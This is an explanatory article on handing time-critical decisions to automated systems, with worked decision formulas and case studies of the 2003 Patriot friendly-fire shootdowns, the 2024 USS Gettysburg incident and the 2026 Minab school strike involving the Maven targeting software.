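# Handing time-critical decisions to automated systems that use or show only part of the available information

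## What it means to hand an urgent decision to a machine

Automated systems make or influence many decisions that leave people only seconds or minutes to act, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile, when to brake a train ahead of an earthquake, or which way to steer an aircraft to avoid another. Computers were given this work because they read instruments and apply rules faster than people do. But a system that must respond in seconds usually uses only part of the available information, and the person in charge often sees even less. When such a decision goes wrong, investigators and courts have to work out how much time there was, what information someone already had, and who is responsible for the result.

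### Delegation and its three forms

Delegation here means letting an automated system make a decision, or letting its recommendation settle the decision in practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, uses a stricter definition, under which whoever delegates also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes delegation from mere activation, in which a person triggers a machine that cannot run without the command. When one person delegates to another, the second accepts both the function and responsibility for the task. Software can take over the function, including the power to decide, but it cannot accept responsibility, which stays with people, though not always with the person nearest the controls.

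Delegation takes three forms. In the mildest, a decision aid recommends, ranks or warns, and a person takes the final action. In the second, a system in automatic mode acts unless a person stops it. In the third, the system acts alone, and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

Military policy makes similar distinctions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that lets an operator break off the engagement. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that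 defend bases or crewed vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people.

The same machine can be used with different degrees of human control, because policy can limit a system to advising its operator even when it is built to do much more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its manufacturer, Anduril, describes the operator as "on the loop", supervising a drone that can run a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

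According to a case study by ShakeAlert (2022), the earthquake-warning system that the US Geological Survey manages, southern California's commuter railway, Metrolink, began sending earthquake warnings to train engineers on one line in September 2021. The engineers then had to brake by hand. From May 2022 the warnings slowed or stopped trains on that line automatically, because Metrolink wanted to rule out human error, including slow reactions. In 2023 it extended the system to all the lines it owns and operates, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *Metrolink’s Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential*.

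A person who approves a machine's proposals without examining them has delegated the decision to the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's steps stop paying close attention to them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents on five levels by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask permission only at risky moments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. It proposes measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals that testers have planted and blocked from taking effect.

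### Decision time

Decision time runs from the first usable warning to the last moment when action can still change the outcome. It can't start until sensors have registered the threat, software has interpreted the readings and a message has reached whoever will act. The physical response also takes time, so the last useful moment to brake a train, for example, comes well before an earthquake's shaking reaches it.

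The warning time an earthquake alert gives is the time between a user receiving it and the damaging S-waves arriving, so delays in issuing or delivering the alert shorten it. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed ground motion recorded in two earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023 through EPIC, an algorithm that ShakeAlert uses. They added delivery delays modelled on data from a phone app in the United States. In the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, where many stations stood near the epicentre, EPIC issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the rupture began. In the magnitude 7.5 earthquake nine hours later, it took 10.4 seconds, because the algorithm waits until four stations have triggered and stations in that area were sparse. The difference of almost six seconds was large, given that even well-placed users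 in strongly shaken areas would have had at most about 20 seconds of warning.

Waiting also made the estimates more accurate. EPIC's first estimate put the larger earthquake 14 kilometres from its true location; by seven seconds after the start, the error was down to 1.5 kilometres. The magnitude estimate rose from 5.6 to a peak of 6.7 over about eight seconds, still far below the true 7.8. Somebody has to decide when a rough estimate is good enough to act on.

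Some deadlines come from the organisation rather than the threat. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), examines military decision aids, which armed forces call decision support systems. It cites estimates that such software could cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. In its observations on the report, the ICRC points out that armies recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Unlike an incoming missile, a planned attack often has no fixed deadline. In such cases the software shortens the time people take to decide, although the time available, which is the decision time in the strict sense, may be much longer.

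### Where information drops out

Available information is everything relevant that a person, sensor or database already held at the moment of decision. Used information is the part of it that the system included in its calculation. Shown information is the part that was displayed to the responsible person in time to affect the decision. Information can be left out of the calculation, the display or both, and these omissions need different fixes. Adding a sensor does not help an operator if the display omits its reading, and if the software never read a record, a clearer screen will not correct that.

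A system may fail to use available information for several ordinary reasons. It may read too few sensors, or only one of the two its makers installed. (Where there is no sensor, the information does not exist, and better software cannot recover it.) It may rely on a record that nobody has updated, or have no connection to the database that holds the newer one. It may also have only local data. EPIC's 14-kilometre error probably arose this way, because every station that had triggered by then was north of the epicentre.

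Discarding past data is another cause. Marcou and colleagues explain that EPIC's updates missed the rupture's spread onto the main fault because EPIC estimates magnitude from at most four seconds of data at each station. A method with a longer window reached an estimate of magnitude 7.5, but only 40 seconds after the earthquake began. Designers often limit how much past data a system uses to make it faster, and they may have good reason to do so.

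When information is lost between the system and the screen, the usual fault is a display that omits part of it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recounts how the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard. The ship's controllers believed that the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. The ship had the altitude readings, and the investigation found nothing wrong with the hardware or software, but the display left out the rate at which altitude was changing. The crew had to work it out themselves, in combat, by comparing readings from different moments. Information that operators must calculate from a display is effectively missing when they have no time to do the calculation.

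Merging analyses causes a subtler loss. Holland Michel describes decision aids that combine several analyses, each of which once had its own human check, into one proposed plan. The user can approve or reject the plan but has little means of telling which of the analyses behind it is weak.

### Why some filtering is necessary

The screen should not show everything. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (2013) describe their 1990s work for NASA's Mission Control, where engineers monitored pressures, temperatures, voltages and speeds from the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If a fault appeared while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to continue, halt or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and halting too early could force it down in the ocean. Psychologists had found that people can hold roughly five to nine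 items in mind at once, and perhaps only two amid distractions. Each additional number on the screen took time to read, while the fault continued to do damage.

Horvitz and Barry turned the choice of what to display into a calculation. Let E stand for the readings already on the screen and e for some further readings that the computer holds. A(E) is the action that a skilled engineer would choose from E alone. The expected value of revealing e is then

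EVRI = eu[A(E + e)] − eu[A(E)]

where eu is expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and the computer works out those probabilities from all the evidence it has. If the further readings would leave the engineer's action unchanged, their value is zero, however interesting they are. A second version of the formula also counts the delay that reading them causes, so the net value can fall below zero, and then the display does better without them.

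The second version of their software, Vista, entered service in 1993. It ranked possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected utility, and enlarged the panel for whichever subsystem was in trouble. Engineers could still call up any other reading by hand. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees liked it, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in decisions. This method can narrow the gap between the information a system uses and the information it shows. But the computer calculates relevance only from the evidence and model it already has, so it gives no weight to a record in another database or a kind of fault that the modellers left out.

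### When a check is worth its delay

An operator who doubts an alarm can use some of the decision time to check it. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on five quantities. Suppose a gas alarm sounds in a chemical plant, and the operator can either shut the plant down at once or first compare the alarm with a second sensor and a camera. Let p be the chance that the alarm is false, c the share of false alarms that the check catches, F the loss from acting on a false alarm, d the chance that the delay lets a real leak do harm, and T the size of that harm.

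Acting at once costs p·F on average, from needless shutdowns. Checking first costs p·(1−c)·F, for the false alarms that slip past the check, plus (1−p)·d·T, for the real leaks that do harm in the meantime. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. A check is worth its delay when

p·c·F > (1−p)·d·T

Suppose p = 0.1, c = 0.8, d = 0.05, and F and T are both 100. Checking prevents an expected loss of 8 and adds an expected loss of 4.5, so the operator should check. If the gas spreads faster and d is 0.2, checking still prevents a loss of 8 but adds one of 18, so the operator should shut the plant at once. The two losses are equal when d is just under 0.09.

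The value of c depends largely on what the screen shows. If the screen omits the second sensor, so that the check catches only 40 per cent of false alarms, the saving falls to 4, which is less than the original cost of 4.5, even though the gas spreads no faster. With a poor enough display, obeying the alarm is the better policy, and it is a little unfair to blame the operator for doing so. The rule also assumes that a check never clears a real leak by mistake. If it wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the real leaks that the delay alone would have left harmless, the cost of checking would rise from 4.5 to about 8.8, and obeying the alarm would again be the better policy.

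Designers and managers do this calculation before an emergency, when they choose how to delegate the decision and the level at which an alarm sounds. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* starts from the premise that a warning is useful only if the protective action costs less than the damage it prevents. Missed alerts must therefore cost more than false ones, and users who can tolerate many false alerts should set a low alert threshold. Even users who can tolerate few should set it well below the level of shaking that causes damage, because otherwise missed alerts become the most common outcome.

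That reasoning works for a train, which can start again after a needless stop, but it works poorly for a missile. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter control over tasks whose effects nobody can undo, which are the tasks where F in the rule is very large.

### Automation bias and legal responsibility

Human oversight is a person's duty and practical ability to check, correct or stop an automated system. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output or miss what it does not flag despite contrary evidence, weakens that oversight. Cummings considers it a particular problem when people must work through many possibilities under time pressure, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Experimental measurements of the effect vary by task and design. In the gas-alarm rule, automation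 bias lowers c because an operator who checks the second sensor expecting it to confirm the alarm will catch fewer false alarms.

The law has four main ways of assigning responsibility for harm, and one accident can involve several. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms somebody else, who can then claim compensation. Product liability holds a manufacturer or seller responsible for harm from a defective product, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. Regulatory penalties are fines or restrictions that a public authority imposes for breaking its rules, whether or not the breach injured anyone. Under criminal law, the state can punish a person, and in some countries a company, usually on proof of a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. None of the four ordinarily treats the software as the wrongdoer. In armed conflict, the ICRC holds that individuals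 and their commanders are responsible for the legality of an attack and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program. But it acknowledges that the way people work with decision aids may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

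## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Gettysburg in 2024

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. All three crews thought they were firing at an incoming missile. In the first Patriot shootdown, the crew accepted a wrong classification. In the second, the system launched automatically when nobody had meant to order a launch. On the Gettysburg, the captain made the decision himself, relying on equipment that the people around him wrongly believed was working.

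### How Patriot classifies a target

When Patriot's radar detects an object in the air, its computer builds a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The computer compares the track with stored criteria for each kind of threat, such as a typical flight profile. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends out a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A correct reply marks the aircraft as friendly. Getting no reply is ambiguous, because the object could be an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed.

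Kahn and colleagues explain that identifying a target and firing at it are separate steps with separate settings. Operators can identify each track themselves or let the computer do it from the track's location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the threats, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

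John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use that mode. Attitudes changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, but by 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

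### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

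The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. The criteria for that symbol were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat that Iraq actually posed.

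The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two forms of IFF, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because its power supply had failed in a way that the cockpit did not display. The navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to suspect a fault. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment. The board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them might not have saved the aircraft, because a power failure could have silenced both modes. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF signal during the mission.

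Other people had a better view of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board thought it likely that a fuller picture would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also criticised the airspace planning, because the Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to base, which had been written without allowing for the Patriots' positions.

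The crew had about one minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. Under the gas-alarm rule, waiting was a check with a high c, the share of false alarms that a check catches. But waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have struck the battery. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to spotting false alarms. Flight International (2004) reported that these operators were also newly trained.

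According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so a person took the final action. Kahn and colleagues also note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. In practice, the classification had already determined the outcome. US Central Command, which directed American forces in the region, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. No one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's remedies dealt with the silent transponder. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

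### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This put a person back into the decision, but the command that now let the system fire sounds like a preparatory step.

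In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, wanted only to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor, using its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found an F/A-18 instead of a missile and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

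Accounts differ about what the operators were looking at. Central Command concluded that people at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article by Thomas Ricks reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's account, the track did not correspond to any real object, and the launch crew never knew that they had engaged an aircraft. If Hawley is right, examining the track more closely would not have revealed an F/A-18, though it might have shown that there was no missile. If all three posts were relying on the same false track, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

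An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that enough evidence was available after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who overestimated the system's reliability. That is a good defence of the order, because the arrangement of standby launchers and automatic mode made the misunderstanding easy. Whether it also excuses the failure to abort depends on how much of the evidence the director could see and absorb in the seconds after the unexpected launch.

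White's father, a combat pilot in Vietnam, said publicly that he did not hold the operators responsible. White's widow sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, but a federal court in Massachusetts dismissed the suit in 2008, before any trial on whether the design was at fault.

### The odds that an alarm is real

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the panel attributed the friendly-fire incidents in general to the difficulty of tracking a single missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. Those aircraft flew repeatedly, which increased the opportunities for a mistake.

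Let r be the number of friendly flights for each enemy missile, f the chance that the system takes a friendly flight for a missile, and h the chance that it recognises a real one. Then

odds that an alarm is real = h : r·f

Suppose r is 4,000 and the system never misses a real missile, so h is 1. If it misjudges one friendly flight in 4,000, it produces as many false alarms as true ones. If it misjudges one in 1,000, four out of five alarms are false, even though the system judges 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

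Hawley counts eleven engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. At 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, nine missiles would mean 36,000 friendly flights, or one shootdown for every 18,000. That error rate would be low for almost any machine, but nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. Alarms of the kind that led to the Tornado shootdown were probably wrong more often, since all nine real missiles were ballistic.

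These figures can be used in the rule for deciding when a check is worth its delay. Suppose that p, the share of alarms that are false, is two in eleven, and that a check catches 80 per cent of false alarms. If losing a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the check is worthwhile if the delay lets fewer than about 18 per cent of real missiles do harm. Crews should therefore check when a threat is slow or doubtful, but they may not have time when a ballistic missile is seconds from impact.

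The panel concluded that the Army had given Patriot too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also criticised poor identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as writing that the weakness behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise". The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it.

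Training had made things worse. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. Ballistic missiles were only a small share of the objects on their screens.

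### The case for automatic mode

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, required them to get specific permission for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no damage only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

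Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks highly automated defences are sometimes necessary. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one. If many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving every shot may be overwhelmed, so distrusting the system can be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

A compromise that lets the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but requires approval for everything else protects friendly aircraft only if the system classifies tracks correctly. The battery that killed White was in almost exactly that setting. The system can still fire automatically at a false track that it has labelled as a missile. A launch rule for missiles therefore needs some independent evidence that the missile exists, such as data from a second sensor, and a system could compare the two sensors' data faster than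 any operator.

Hawley's remedies concern people more than software. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, and to practise on difficult cases instead of routine drills. The Army has since added oversight of engagement decisions and now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved soldiers on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

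### The Gettysburg

The Gettysburg carried Aegis, a naval air defence system whose automatic functions closely resemble Patriot's. In December 2024 the ship was responsible for defending the group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) uses it to reconstruct the night, with times given in Greenwich time.

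The carrier launched air strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. on 21 December. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg's group lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft exchange their positions. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and the Navy reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

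Several other things went wrong at about the same time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a helicopter landing that reduced the coverage of the ship's radar and a change of shift in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The ship's IFF and the radar of an airborne early-warning aircraft were also faulty. The returning F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

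The Gettysburg fired one missile at 11.25 p.m. and another within the next minute. The crew of the first jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew lit their afterburners and waited, and the other missile passed about 100 feet away. The ship tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

On the carrier, the group's lawyer noticed the first sign of trouble when he saw symbols for friendly aircraft where the watch had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire did go out, but people ignored or did not hear them. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025)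 reports that investigators also thought the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot. The two launches were about a minute apart, so an admiral who first learned of the mistake from the radio had very little time to prevent it.

The watch's beliefs about its equipment mattered as much as the faults. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, and the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, sometimes displaying out-of-date information. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who had just come on shift did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

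Operators who wrongly believe their identification equipment is working can greatly overestimate the odds that a silent object is hostile. Let q be the chance that a friendly aircraft fails to identify itself, and assume that an enemy missile never identifies itself. Silence then multiplies the odds that the object is hostile by 1/q. With working equipment q might be 0.01, so silence would multiply the odds by 100. If the equipment has failed, q is 1 and the odds don't change. The Patriot crew faced the same problem with the Tornado, but there the main fault was in the aircraft, where the crew couldn't detect it. The Gettysburg's fault was on board, and the ship's watchstanders had seen it before.

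### Responsibility for the Gettysburg

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was neither reasonable nor prudent, and that it was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They acknowledged that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team was unable to help him regain a good one. They also found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

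This standard is demanding because it judges the captain by the information that was available, while he acted largely on what his screens showed, and they labelled the jets "unknown". The investigators justified it partly by arguing that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew beforehand. But The War Zone reports that crews had not properly passed word of the failures up the chain of command, which makes it less clear how much he knew. The Navy has redacted the published report so heavily that outsiders cannot check which evidence should have changed his mind.

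The investigators also faulted others up and down the chain of command, both for missing warning signs and for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

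Officials said at the time that Hodges was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), and he had served about two years, a standard tour. Some reports nevertheless give the impression that the Navy dismissed him. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that another captain had "relieved" him, which is the usual naval term for taking over a command. By contrast, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states that the Navy removed the Truman's captain for loss of confidence after a collision two months after the shootdown. For the Gettysburg, a senior officer told reporters only that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" and felt no obligation to publish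 them.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. Both systems can identify threats and launch missiles without human input, so the services differed mostly in how they told their people to use them. The Army's guidance favoured automatic engagement and its training relied on rote drills, while the Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that IFF equipment might well be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not respond.

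The Navy's approach of keeping humans in control had already failed in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly, and Kahn and colleagues treat the crew's error as a failure to trust the system under extreme stress. But Cummings emphasised that the display did not show the altitude trend, which suggests that its design was also partly to blame. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two services rests on doctrine and a handful of accidents, so it cannot establish which service's method is safer overall.

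The 1991 manual also required crews to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and they received no correct IFF response. This rule is defensible for a ship that may have only seconds to defend itself, but it means that in an emergency a Navy crew can treat an unanswered signal much as Patriot's software does. The manual's warning about faulty equipment was supposed to guard against this, but it described only a general possibility. The Gettysburg's new watch needed to know, at the change of shift, that the ship's own IFF was failing that night.

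## AI-supported targeting: the strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American military records still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The planners were using the Maven Smart System, a program that gathers intelligence and suggests targets and the weapons to strike them with. Unlike the Patriot and Gettysburg crews, they did not think a missile was seconds away. The target was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel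 had chosen when to attack.

Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next door. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' later figure of 168.

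### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work, and the data company Palantir became its main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains the project's main software platform, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

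Maven first merges data from many sources onto one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts have to confirm the labels. When a user selects a target, the program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it and compares how far away they are, how soon they could attack and how much fuel they would need. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

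Maven also helps senior commanders approve strikes, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). It uses large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A person approves each strike, so Maven is a decision aid. The main dispute about Minab is whether Maven's recommendation had already settled the decision before a person approved the strike.

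### Speed and staffing

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that one program now does work that used to take eight or nine programs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before Maven.

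These figures measure output. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often a target was wrong. If forces make n strikes a day and a share e of them rest on a wrong record, the expected number of wrong strikes a day is n·e. Suppose that one record in 1,000 is wrong in a way that matters. Forces that strike 100 targets a day would then hit a wrong one about every ten days, and forces that strike 1,000 would hit about one a day. To keep the number of mistakes constant after that increase, the military would have to reduce the error rate in its records to one in 10,000.

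*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 strikes in Iran in the first month. At the same hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, that would mean 13 wrong targets.

### What the United States knew about the building

The school building was once inside the perimeter of an IRGC naval base. A wall was built between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as described by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and posted on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

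An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times finding that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, but an automated replacement is years late.

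The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had already stood for at least three years by then, so the age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation. To see that something had changed, a reviewer had to compare it with still older imagery, and a reviewer who trusted the naval label had little reason to do that.

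CNN's reporting points to a later failure. According to *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an account of CNN's story by Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, senior commanders bypassed warnings in a database that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV has an obvious interest in making the commanders look bad. If the account is right, though, the planners had two separate problems. The analyst's note was available but never entered the targeting process, and people set aside warnings that they were shown. Linking the databases would fix only the first problem.

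There were chances to catch the mistake before the launch. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military lawyers examine Central Command's target list, and that reviewers would have gone over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Anyone who noticed something odd could have asked for a software comparison of images to check for changes. Commanders could also order target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone asked for either check.

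Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose main job was to ask whether civilians were in the building, did not assess the site. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg attributed their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the team's role.

### Maven or the target list

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who compiled the target list. The compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance, and had probably been on a list that the military built up over decades. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, so by this account it had little to do with a building already on the list. Albergotti argues that software probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school.

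Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, described a larger role for Maven. They said that it had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

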